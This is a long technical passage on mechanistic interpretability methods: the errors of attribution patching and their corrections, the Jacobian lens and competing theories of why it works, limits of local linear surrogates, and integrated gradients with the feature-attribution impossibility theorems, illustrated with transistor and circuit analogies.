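The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The corrected estimates add the quadratic term, either once for the whole change or at each of five equal steps along the path. The last column shows how many of the true top five heads, on average, were also in attribution patching's top five.

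| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | True top five found by attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18% | 12% | 3.0% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 20% | 8.4% | 3.5% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 17% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 87% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22% | 47% | 18% | 82% |
| GPT-2 Small, greater-than | 44% | 34% | 23% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual | 53% | 51% | 49% | 46% |
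| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 52% | 43% | 41% | 47% |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 69% | 66% | 64% | 31% |

On IOI prompts, the five-step correction removed most of the error in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, so that error came mostly from curvature, as the theory predicts.

Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 detects repeated names and has the seventh-largest true effect of the model's 144 heads, 0.765. Attribution patching gave a first-order estimate of 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so an explanation based on only the top 20 heads would have omitted it. A one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's score of 1.32 correctly marked the original estimate as unreliable, but the actual error was 3.4 times that estimate.

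Attribution patching was better at ranking than its numerical errors suggest. On the same GPT-2 task, it found 19 of the 20 most important heads. On factual prompts with Llama, it found fewer than half of the top five, but random guessing would have found less than 1%. It can still narrow a search, but the exact effects of the heads it selects need checking.

### Errors that more steps did not remove

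Curvature does not easily explain the factual results. Dividing the path into K steps reduces the limit on the leftover error by a factor of K², so five steps should reduce that limit 25-fold. On Llama's factual prompts, the error fell only from 51% to 49%.

The error of integrated gradients, which averages the slope at several points along the same path, levelled off at almost the same values. With 10 points, it was 41% for Gemma-2-2B and 64% for Pythia-410M. On Pythia's IOI prompts, it was still 18% with 35 points. For a smooth model, both methods must approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows.

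One possible explanation is that the output jumps somewhere along the path, over a stretch so narrow that the sampled points miss it. Another is that the gradients and the patching runs measured slightly different quantities. Zhang and Wang do not establish the cause. The 53% therefore measures how much attribution patching and activation patching disagree, and curvature may account for only a small part of that disagreement.

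### When the correction makes things worse

The one-step correction raised the error from 22% to 47% for Pythia-410M on IOI prompts. Zhang and Wang attribute this to changes too large for a quadratic to describe.

The same thing happens to a transistor with a steady current of 1 mA when its base voltage falls by 75 mV. The current falls by 0.95 mA, but the tangent predicts a fall of 3 mA, which is impossible because the current can't fall by more than 1 mA. Adding the quadratic term, +4.5 mA, makes the error larger by predicting a rise of 1.5 mA. Taking five steps of 15 mV, with the slope and curvature at the start of each step, predicts a fall of 0.88 mA.

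A second-order correction therefore has a limited range too. It is usually more accurate than the tangent for small enough changes, but it may not improve a bad estimate.

### Error by type of component

Across all components, including the many that hardly matter, the typical errors were smaller for some types of activation. These are medians from factual prompts in several models:

| What the patch replaces | Attribution patching | One-step correction |
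|---|---|---|
| Output of an attention head | 4–7% | 0.5–1.3% |
| A neuron after its activation function | 4–6% | 4–6% |
| A neuron before its activation function | 33–35% | 12–16% |
| Output of a whole MLP | 46% | 16% |
| Whole residual stream | 42–45% | 14% |

These results support Nanda's rule and also show why a median can be misleading. In Gemma-2-2B, the median head had an error of 7.4%, while the five most important heads, the kind researchers usually care about, had an average error of 52% of the range of effects.

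### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang's main claim is that the important curvature comes from the layers after the component, not from the component itself. For a neuron with input z and activation function f, they compared f″(z) with the second derivative of the final output M with respect to z. In three models, the second derivative of M was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Although f″(z) is easy to calculate, using it to correct the first-order estimate gave errors above 750%.

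The chain rule explains why the shortcut fails. If g stands for everything after the neuron, so that M = g(f(z)), then

second derivative of M = g′·f″ + g″·(f′)²

The term with g″ comes from curvature in the later layers. The other term is the neuron's own curvature, f″, multiplied by the slope g′ of the later layers. Even if those layers were linear, f″ alone would be wrong by a factor of g′, which differs between neurons and can be negative. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that a neuron's own curvature is unimportant.

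When a linear estimate passes through a neuron's activation function, that function probably causes most of the error. Replacing a neuron's input with its value from the other prompt has exactly the same effect as replacing its output, because the later layers receive the same number either way, so only the linear estimates differ. The typical error was about 35% when the estimate had to pass through the activation function and about 5% when it started at the neuron's output.

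For attention heads and the residual stream, Zhang and Wang's claim holds for a simpler reason. The patch replaces the component's output, so any curvature must come later. Checking the component alone therefore isn't enough, and the same is true in a circuit. A 1 mV signal is well within the limit at the base of the running example's transistor, but it becomes 0.4 V at the collector. If that voltage drove the base of a second transistor directly, it would be 80 times the second transistor's limit.

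Limits on the error can grow with every layer when they are multiplied through a deep network, so Zhang and Wang give a bound only for a single component, input and change. A circuit designer avoids this growth by checking every transistor.

Even that bound depends on L, the limit on how fast the Hessian changes, which was estimated from three points along the path. The leftover error stayed within the estimated bound in 82% of the tests on GPT-2 and 95% on Gemma-2-2B. In the other tests, the estimate of L was too low, so the estimated bound is not guaranteed to hold.

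### Errors that repeat

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that attribution patching's errors follow patterns. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and when the method misestimated a component's effect on some prompts, it usually erred in the same way on others.

Within a single prompt, many errors also have the same sign. This would be expected in a transistor, because the second-order term always raises the current. In a language model, the shared sign makes a simple correction possible. For each layer of Gemma-2-9B they tested, Zhang and colleagues measured the exact effects of 64 representative neurons, shifted the other estimates by the median error among those neurons, and made another 192 exact measurements on neurons with large estimates. The average error was 17% to 26% lower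 than when they used the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates.

The uncorrected estimates were already good in this case. The errors of all 14,336 neurons in a layer added up to only 1.4% to 1.8% of the sum of their true effects. In such a total, accurate estimates for most neurons can hide large errors for a few.

Averaging over many prompts doesn't remove an error that repeats across them. Zhang and colleagues used 50 prompts to measure each attention head's average error, then used it to correct the estimated average effects for 100 new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error by 75% and 79% in two models with about 8 billion parameters. Using the measurements from the 50 prompts without attribution patching's linear estimates gave 6 to 15 times more error than combining the two, so the linear estimates still contained much useful information.

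The correction can also make estimates worse. It raised the error by 52% on IOI prompts in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues had mostly measured heads when their estimated effects were large, and the errors in those cases may not have been typical. A correction learned on one set of prompts therefore needs to be tested on others.

### A robot model where the estimates failed

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared attribution patching with activation patching in two models that control robots, turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. They changed the instructions, for example by replacing "left" with "right", and patched the output of self-attention at each layer of the part that generates movements. They then measured how much patching changed the model's error relative to a recorded demonstration.

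The estimated and true effects had a correlation of 0.946 in one model, GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 in the other, π0.5, a value not statistically distinguishable from zero. For some layers of π0.5, the estimated effects of changing the direction in the instruction were far too small and had the wrong sign. They were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the true effects were roughly −0.05 to −0.35. Leaving out changes of direction raised π0.5's correlation only to 0.097.

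Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that these layers may have a threshold or saturate, but did not test this. They found the largest gaps in early layers, where a change still has to pass through more nonlinear steps.

The measured quantity may also contribute to the poor estimates. It is a squared error that training minimises, and near a minimum the slope averages out to zero, so a first-order estimate can miss most of the effect. But first-order estimates were good for GR00T N1.7, which uses the same kind of squared error, so this can't be the whole explanation. The two models differ in several ways, including how instructions enter the part that generates movements, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

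### Estimates close to the output

The most accurate first-order estimates come from patches with almost no network left after them. *Whose Effect Is It?* replaced the whole residual stream at the last position after the final block, where only a normalisation and the unembedding matrix remain. Its first-order estimates of the average effect had median errors of 0.05% to 3.8% across 13 models.

These estimates differ slightly from those of attribution patching because they use the slope halfway between the two activations instead of the slope at the start, which makes the quadratic term cancel. For a 25 mV rise at a transistor's base, the slope at the starting voltage underestimates the change in current by 42%, while the slope 12.5 mV above it underestimates the change by only 4%.

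Most of the tests also included every pair of prompts in both directions, which lets errors cancel even with the usual slopes. If the transistor's base voltage rises by 25 mV and then returns, the tangent underestimates the first change by 42% and overestimates the second by 58%. The average is only 8% too large. This error is about twice the midpoint error and has the opposite sign, as *Whose Effect Is It?* predicts for small enough changes. The study found opposite signs in 880 of 882 cases.

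So ordinary attribution patching should also give accurate averages at this point in the network, with roughly twice the error. But estimates for individual prompts may still be inaccurate, since large errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average, as they do for the transistor.

### What separates the good cases from the bad

The error depends on the size of the change. In Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and Wang found a typical error for an attention head of 7.4% when they replaced a random token, 16% when they used activations from an unrelated prompt, and 18% when they set the activations to zero. They also tested much smaller changes by splitting GPT-2's residual stream into thousands of features and patching these one at a time. The estimated and true effects had a correlation above 0.999. This is encouraging for researchers who study individual features, but changing many features at once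 is a larger change, and researchers who do so also have to account for interactions between the features.

Whether a change δ counts as small depends on its length relative to the scale on which the network curves. The typical change to a head's output was more than six times as long in Gemma-2-2B as in GPT-2, but the typical errors were similar, at 7.4% in Gemma-2-2B and 5.1% in GPT-2. A researcher therefore can't take a limit on the length of δ from one model and apply it to another.

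The error also depends on what lies between the patch and the output. In GPT-2, the Hessian typically changed about 650 times faster along the path for heads in the first layer than for heads in the last. But even a patch near the output can have a nonlinear effect. Gemma-2-9B, which *Whose Effect Is It?* analysed separately from the 13 other models, passes its final scores through an S-shaped function that limits their size. The typical error at the end of the network was 6.1% with this function and 3.3% without it.

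Removing a nonlinearity doesn't always reduce the error, however. Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed every normalisation layer from GPT-2 models and briefly retrained them to recover performance. Attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate, so normalisation was probably not the main source of its error in those models.

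Attention is a more likely source of first-order error, at least for some interventions. *Whose Effect Is It?* also trained patches that replace the activation along only one direction, chosen to change the output as much as possible. First-order theory predicts a maximum effect for any such patch, but at least one trained patch exceeded it at 4,894 of 18,221 places inside six small models. Holding the attention weights fixed removed 85% of the patches' effect at these places. Some of the trained patches made the model attend to a position that it had mostly ignored. The slope at the original activations can badly underestimate such a change.

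When the whole activation was replaced instead, 90% of the effect, summed over all the places tested, remained with the attention weights fixed. Saturated attention can therefore cause very large errors without being the usual cause of error in ordinary attribution patching. A researcher can check whether it is the cause in a particular case by repeating both the exact patch and the linear estimate with the attention weights fixed and seeing whether the gap between them closes.

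## Can one averaged linear map describe a model across many inputs?

A tangent is computed at one operating point, so attribution patching needs a new gradient for every prompt. The Jacobian lens instead uses the same matrix for every prompt, with one matrix per layer of a language model. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They average the model's Jacobians over many prompts and use the result to translate internal activations into words.

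### How the lens works

A small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t can affect the final residual stream at that position and at every later one, because later positions attend to earlier ones. Each of these effects has its own Jacobian. The averaged Jacobian for the layer is

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like the model's training data. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J_ℓ and treat the result as if it were the model's final residual stream:

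lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ·h))

Here norm is the model's last normalisation, W_U is its unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The readout is the list of tokens with the highest scores. An older method, the logit lens, applies the same steps to h without J_ℓ.

The averaging is meant to separate what a model generally tends to output from how it uses a concept in one prompt. Suppose an activation represents "spider". Strengthening it might raise the score of "8" in a question about legs, and the score of the French word for spider in a translation exercise. These effects differ between prompts and mostly average out. If strengthening the activation also tends to make the model output "spider" at some point, that effect remains in the average.

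### Do the lens's directions have the expected effects?

Each row of W_U·J_ℓ is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token. Gurnee and colleagues used prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" to test whether the model uses these directions. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

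On 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, so the model probably computes the answer from the concept. This makes it less likely that the "spider" direction works only because it contains some of the "8" direction.

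They also built a vector for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that imply the concept in different ways. They split each vector into a combination of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The combination explained only about 10–15% of the vector's variance. The table shows how often each swap produced the predicted answer on 90 prompts.

| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer |
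|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The part of the vector made of lens directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens directions held at their original values | 6% |

A single direction can also affect answers to several different questions. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred where the original concept's direction was already weak in the activation.

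Some computations don't use these directions. When the model read a Spanish passage and had to name a famous author who wrote in that language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the same swap.

*MicroLens* (2026) tests the lens on Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model. Swaps worked for 73% and 45% of pairs on two fact-lookup tasks, but for one of 100 pairs on an antonym task. In one antonym example, the swap failed and the lens showed formatting tokens, although the activation contained the word "comfortable". A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

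The lens does badly on the usual test of a surrogate, which is how closely it matches the model's outputs. Gurnee and colleagues compared it with the logit lens and the tuned lens, which trains a linear map and a constant for each layer to reproduce the model's next-token probabilities. The Jacobian lens predicted the next token worst of the three through most of the network. Yet on questions with an intermediate step, erasing its directions for intermediate concepts changed the output about twice as much as erasing the other lenses' directions. As with Anthropic's larger transcoders, matching the model's outputs better did not mean predicting the effects of changes better.

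### Noise in the early layers and other limits

In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are noisy and mostly meaningless. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers lack content the model could put into words, or the averaged Jacobian misses it.

At least some of the noise seems to come from the lens. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a variant that produces far fewer incoherent tokens in early layers and finds directions with larger effects on the output. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, this variant averages in the same way but replaces the ordinary derivatives with ones modified by layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for dividing an output among its inputs.

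The lens is also limited to concepts that are single tokens, so it shows "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot". It lists concepts without showing how they relate to each other. Some readouts make no sense even in the middle layers. Combinations of lens directions never explain more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explain.

How well the method works may also depend on the model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. Using more data didn't change the result. Gurnee and colleagues mostly studied far larger models, and leave open whether smaller ones represent concepts in this form as richly, or at all.

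### The lens as a best-fitting line

By Stein's lemma, a function's average slope equals the slope of its best-fitting line when the inputs are Gaussian. Yan and colleagues therefore interpret the lens as approximating the best linear prediction of the model's future final-layer states from its current activation.

This forecast has two sources of error. Even the best linear fit can't capture nonlinear behavior, and if the activations aren't Gaussian, the averaged Jacobian isn't the slope of that fit. Yan and colleagues measured both errors in Qwen3-8B and found that they are larger in layers further from the output, which they offer as the reason for the noise in early layers.

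They calculate the total squared error by adding the squared error of the best line to the squared difference between the two slopes. But the first quantity is an error in the output and the second is an error in the slope, so they have different units. The second term should be the average squared size of

(best-fitting slope − averaged Jacobian) · (h − average h)

The sum in the paper is correct only in special cases, such as when the activation's coordinates are uncorrelated and each have variance one. The trends in the two separate errors don't depend on this sum.

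An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues gives the least-squares account some support. For each of about 12,700 words, they averaged the activations just before the model would say it, subtracted the average for other words, and corrected for correlations between coordinates. Under the assumptions of Stein's lemma, this "template lens" should find roughly the same directions as the Jacobian lens without computing derivatives. For single-token concepts, it performed about as well as the Jacobian lens at both readouts and swaps, but it sometimes skipped to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. Gurnee and colleagues note that the model's output depends on more than the one activation, which the simple form of the lemma does not account for.

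Some pairs of positions also affect the average much more than others. Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the Jacobian for every pair and found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total. In many of these pairs, the two positions are close together. Others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones.

When Yan and colleagues built the lens from only the largest 20% of pairs, its average score for showing the right intermediate concepts rose from 18.7 to 22.1 across six tasks. The original lens thus includes some pairs that add more noise than information. The score didn't improve on questions that require two steps of factual recall, and with only the largest 1% of pairs, the average fell to 16.5, below the original lens's score.

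### The lens as a filter for consistent effects

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) reject the appeal to Stein's lemma because activations are far from Gaussian. A few of a model's activations can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They also point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians averaged.

For example, suppose a layer holds two numbers. In half of all contexts it passes both on unchanged, and in the other half it reverses the sign of the second. Both numbers always affect the output at full strength, but the averaged Jacobian passes on the first and multiplies the second by zero. The average doesn't match the layer's behavior in either kind of context, though it shows which number has a consistent effect.

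Ostrow and colleagues tested whether real models behave like this by computing 768 Jacobians in each of four language models, on text that included news, code, contracts and poems. They compared the Jacobians' singular values, which measure how much each matrix stretches or shrinks its input along its main directions. In their plots, the averaged Jacobian lies apart from the individual ones.

They then split the lens's response to a direction v into three factors:

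size of J_ℓ·v = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

- Magnitude is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on later outputs.
- Lag coherence is the fraction of that effect left after averaging over later positions in the same text.
- Context coherence is the fraction of the remaining effect left after averaging over different texts.

Suppose a change always has an effect of size 2. Within a text, the effect is the same at every later position, but it is positive in three quarters of texts and negative in the rest. The magnitude is 2, the lag coherence is 1 and the context coherence is 0.5, so the lens gives the direction a weight of 1.

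This equation follows from the definitions and holds for any network. The open question is whether the directions that represent meaningful variables are the ones with large, consistent effects. Ostrow and colleagues tested this with small transformers trained on artificial sequences generated by three hidden variables, each moving around its own ring of states. The input included the states only some of the time, so the model had to keep track of them.

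When the variables differed in how long their states persisted, the lens ranked them in order of persistence in every trained model. When the variables moved around the ring at different speeds, the lens ranked the stationary one first, as predicted, and got the full order right in all but one case. In a third test, an extra signal sometimes reversed the meaning of the model's input. The lens again ranked the variables with more consistent effects higher, though the results were noisier.

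The theory also explains why lens directions account for so little variance. Variance measures how much activations differ along a direction, whereas the lens measures how much a change along that direction matters later. The theory fits another result from Gurnee and colleagues. When they told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly". A topic that the model keeps representing across many positions should have high lag coherence.

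Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the three factors only in toy models, but their account fits the swap experiments better than the least-squares account does. For a swap to work in many prompts, the direction must have consistent effects, but the lens doesn't have to predict the output well. In fact, it predicts the next token poorly.

### Why the directions match words

Consistency alone doesn't explain why a direction that represents an intermediate step should also make the model output the corresponding word. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, suggests a reason. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" before it is clear which of them it will need. Many later computations might use "basketball", so storing the concept in a consistent direction is efficient. Some of those computations end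 with the model outputting the word, so the direction's average effect includes a higher score for "basketball". The word may come many tokens later, which would explain why the lens benefits from averaging over later positions.

The reviewer also explains why averaging Jacobians might work better than fitting a line. A fitted line captures everything that tends to follow from a concept, even associations that later layers have yet to compute. A very small change to the activation doesn't trigger those later computations, so its effects show more about what the activation already contains.

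This explanation conflicts with the least-squares account, because for Gaussian activations the two methods would give the same matrix. But suppose an activation x is 1 when the text is about basketball and 0 when it isn't. One output equals x, and a second is 1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The best-fitting line has slope 1 for both outputs. The average slope is 1 for the first output but 0 for the second, because x is never near the threshold. If many concepts are either present or absent like this, the lens's advantage depends on the activations not being Gaussian. The comparison with the tuned lens can't settle this, because the tuned lens also has a different target, which is the next token alone.

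The reviewer finds the lens more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. In one case, an auditor gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, and the model did not use or mention them. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggested that the model had classified the results as an attempt to manipulate it. The reviewer would not have thought of this explanation on first reading. The lens also needs little data to build. The reviewer's team reproduced several of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 prompts.

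Errors in a lens direction probably matter more when researchers change activations than when they only read them. Erasing an inaccurate direction may remove only part of the concept, and strengthening the intervention to compensate also magnifies the error.

### How the lens differs from a small-signal model

A small-signal model has one operating point, but the Jacobian lens averages slopes from about 128,000 token positions. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that the resulting matrix doesn't depend on position. An engineer could similarly average the slopes of a bipolar transistor at steady currents of 0.1, 1 and 10 mA. The slopes are 4, 40 and 400 mA/V, so the average is 148 mA/V, which gives the right sign but the wrong size for the effect at all three currents. For a 1 mV signal at 1 mA, the average predicts a change of 0.148 mA, but the true change is 0.041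 mA.

The lens also multiplies the whole activation by J_ℓ, whereas a tangent applies only to the change from an operating point. Dividing a diode's total voltage by its small-signal resistance is the same kind of mistake. A linear forecast centred on the average activation would be

average output + J_ℓ·(h − average h)

The lens keeps only J_ℓ·h. The terms it drops are the same for every activation, so they cancel when a researcher compares one token's score before normalisation between two activations, but not when the researcher ranks different tokens for a single activation, which is how people usually read the lens.

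The lens works for a simpler reason in the last few layers, where J_ℓ is close to the identity matrix because the residual stream carries an activation forward by exact addition and few updates remain. The lens is then almost the same as the logit lens.

The interventions look more like small signals, since *MicroLens* finds that a swap in Gemma-3-4B moves the activation by only 1–5% of its length. For a small enough change, Taylor's theorem guarantees that the prompt's own Jacobian predicts the effect, but this guarantee doesn't cover a Jacobian averaged over other prompts. The most direct test of the averaged map is to add a token's lens direction at the last position and check whether the model outputs that token next. In Gemma-3-4B, this mostly failed below the top layers. At the layers where the logit lens's directions worked on every item, the Jacobian lens's directions worked on at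 most 7% of items.

Taylor's theorem therefore doesn't explain why a whole activation yields sensible words in the middle layers, or why the same swap works in many prompts. The lens's linear map also doesn't explain why the model's answer changes from 8 legs to 6, because swapping "spider" for "ant" mainly raises the lens's score for "ant" rather than for "6". The lens identified a direction that the model uses to represent the animal, and the model's nonlinear layers computed the number of legs.

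## What can an accurate local surrogate still not show?

A surrogate can be accurate near its operating point and still not show how the system behaves at inputs or states further away, even when the system has only one variable.

### A second resting state

The discussion of recurrent networks used the example of a state x that changes at the rate x − x³. It can rest at −1, 0 or 1. At x = 1, the slope of this rate is 1 − 3x² = −2, so the linear model predicts that any disturbance shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t), where t is time.

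| Starting state | Linear prediction at t = 1 | True state at t = 1 | Predicted final state | True final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 0.85 | −0.26 | 1 | −1 |

The linear model predicts the response to the small disturbance in the first row well. Starting from 0.1, it gets the final state right but the speed wrong, and starting from −0.1 it gets both wrong. The slope of −2 at 1 contains no information about the second stable state at −1 or the threshold at 0 between them, because a system that changes at the rate −2(x − 1) has the same slope at 1 but returns to 1 from every starting state.

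Higher derivatives don't reliably fill the gap. In terms of the disturbance u = x − 1, the full rule is

rate = −2u − 3u² − u³

A second-order model, which keeps the first two terms, puts the threshold at x = 1/3 instead of 0 and predicts that any state below the threshold falls forever. A third-order model is exact, but only because this rule is a cubic.

### Latches and oscillators

A latch is a circuit that stores one bit by holding one of two stable states. In its simplest form, two inverting amplifiers each drive the other's input, so one output is high and the other is low. The small-signal equivalent at either state correctly predicts that a little noise will die out, but it doesn't show that the other state exists or how large a pulse would flip the bit. To find that pulse size, an engineer runs a transient analysis with larger and larger pulses until the latch flips.

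A small-signal model also can't predict how large an oscillation will become. Suppose the output of the clipping amplifier from earlier returns to its input through a filter that passes one frequency and multiplies it by 1.64. For small signals, the gain around the loop is 1.64, so the model correctly predicts that a tiny oscillation will grow. The oscillation stops growing at a peak of 2 V, where clipping has lowered the amplifier's equivalent gain to 0.61 and the gain around the loop to 1. The small-signal model leaves out clipping, so it predicts that the growth never stops.

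An amplifier that clips at 10 V instead of 1 V has the same small-signal model, but its oscillation grows to 20 V. Engineers therefore use the small-signal model to check that an oscillator will start, and a large-signal method to find its amplitude. They can use the equivalent gain, transient analysis, or harmonic balance, which solves the nonlinear equations directly for a repeating waveform.

### When every slope is zero

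A feedforward network has no states to settle into, but it can saturate, which means that its output stops responding to its inputs. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a small network equivalent to

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

The output rises with the sum of the inputs a and b until that sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. When a and b are both 1, every derivative is zero. The tangent there predicts an output of 1 for all inputs, which is exactly right for any change shorter than about 0.71. A certified region of that size would be correct, yet setting both inputs to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

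Activation patching can fail in the same way, even though it involves no approximation. If a researcher sets only a to zero, b keeps the output at 1, and the reverse is also true, so replacing the inputs one at a time would show no effect for either. A spam filter that flags any email containing either of two phrases behaves like this when an email contains both. To find the effect, the researcher has to remove inputs in combination, and 20 inputs have about a million combinations.

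### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, avoids zero slopes by including the model's behaviour further from the input. The user chooses a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of whatever the explanation is about. For the actual input x, the method then calculates

attribution to input i = (x_i − x′_i) × (average slope with respect to input i on the straight line from x′ to x)

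With a baseline of a = b = 0 in the example above, both slopes are 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. Each slope averages 0.5, so each input receives an attribution of 0.5.

The attributions add up to 1, the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for any model smooth enough for the average gradient to be defined. Sundararajan and colleagues say that 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to estimate this average.

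For a model with a single input, the attribution divided by the change in input is the slope of the line between two points on the model's curve. For the diode with a baseline of zero volts, this is the static line, so it mispredicts the response to a small signal. In the saturated network, removing input a alone leaves the output unchanged, even though a has an attribution of 0.5.

The attributions also depend on the baseline:

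| Baseline (a, b) | Output at the baseline | Attribution to a | Attribution to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows are correct for the same network and input, because each makes a different comparison. Attributions also depend on the path taken from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first input. The Shapley rule, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change from their baseline values, attributes half to each. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

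### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline with a neutral prediction, such as a black image or an embedding of zeros. But with a black baseline, every black pixel receives an attribution of zero, because it doesn't differ from the baseline. This is a problem if the object in the picture is black.

The choice of baseline can make a large difference. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients on 500 photographs. The score, where higher is better, was 0.156 with a black image as the baseline, 0.272 with an image of average colour, and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

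Such scores can't settle the choice, because many of them need a baseline of their own. One common test replaces the most important pixels first and measures how the output falls, so someone has to decide what replaces them. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that the replacement can change which method wins, even for a linear model. Integrated gradients is among the best methods when the pixels are replaced with zeros, but plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best when they are replaced with random noise.

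Another option is to average over many baselines, and *FRInGe* (2026) describes several methods that do this. The result then depends less on any single baseline, but the user still has to choose a distribution of baselines, as with LIME's samples. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they used either the typical frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence.

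### What the impossibility theorems prove

The difference between a total change and a slope leads to a more general limit. Consider three models with one input, all of which a small ReLU network can represent:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

For an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, any complete method gives all three models an attribution of 1. Suppose a user sees only this attribution and has to say whether a slightly larger input would raise the output. Whatever rule the user follows, they will answer "yes" with the same probability p for each model. They will be right about the first model with probability p and about the third with probability 1 − p, so their average accuracy on these two models is 1/2, the same as if they had tossed a coin.

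*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves results of this kind for models with many inputs. The theorems assume that the attribution method is complete and linear, as integrated gradients and SHAP are. A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of models are the sums of its attributions for each model; the models themselves need not be linear. If a model adds up a separate function of each input, both methods credit each input with the change in its own function, so the construction in the table works for every input at once.

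The other main assumption is that the set of possible models is moderately rich. It must include models that bend between the baseline and the input, as the last two in the table do. Neural networks easily satisfy this assumption. If the user knew that the model was a straight line, an attribution of 1 would determine its slope.

"No better than random guessing" here means that, under the theorem's assumptions, no rule based on the attributions has a sensitivity and specificity that add up to more than 1, a total that random guessing can reach. Sensitivity is the rule's lowest probability of answering "yes" across all models where "yes" is correct, and specificity is its lowest probability of answering "no" across all models where "no" is correct. Because these are worst-case measures, the result doesn't mean that attributions for a particular trained model are no better than noise, but a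 user would need further evidence to know that they are better.

The results cover several common uses of attributions, including predicting how the output responds to changes near the input, detecting features the model relies on that have no real connection to the task (spurious features), and finding what a person could change to get a different decision (recourse). The results don't cover plain gradients, which aren't complete. In the saturated network, the gradient's attributions add up to 0 although the output differs from the baseline by 1. But the gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small change, which integrated gradients can fail to do.

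The theorem limits what a user can infer from a method's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* wrongly describes it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at the same time, but integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define their task concretely and then run the model on inputs relevant to it. In the example above, running the three models at 1.1 gives outputs of 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, which answers the question. They find that such repeated evaluations can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

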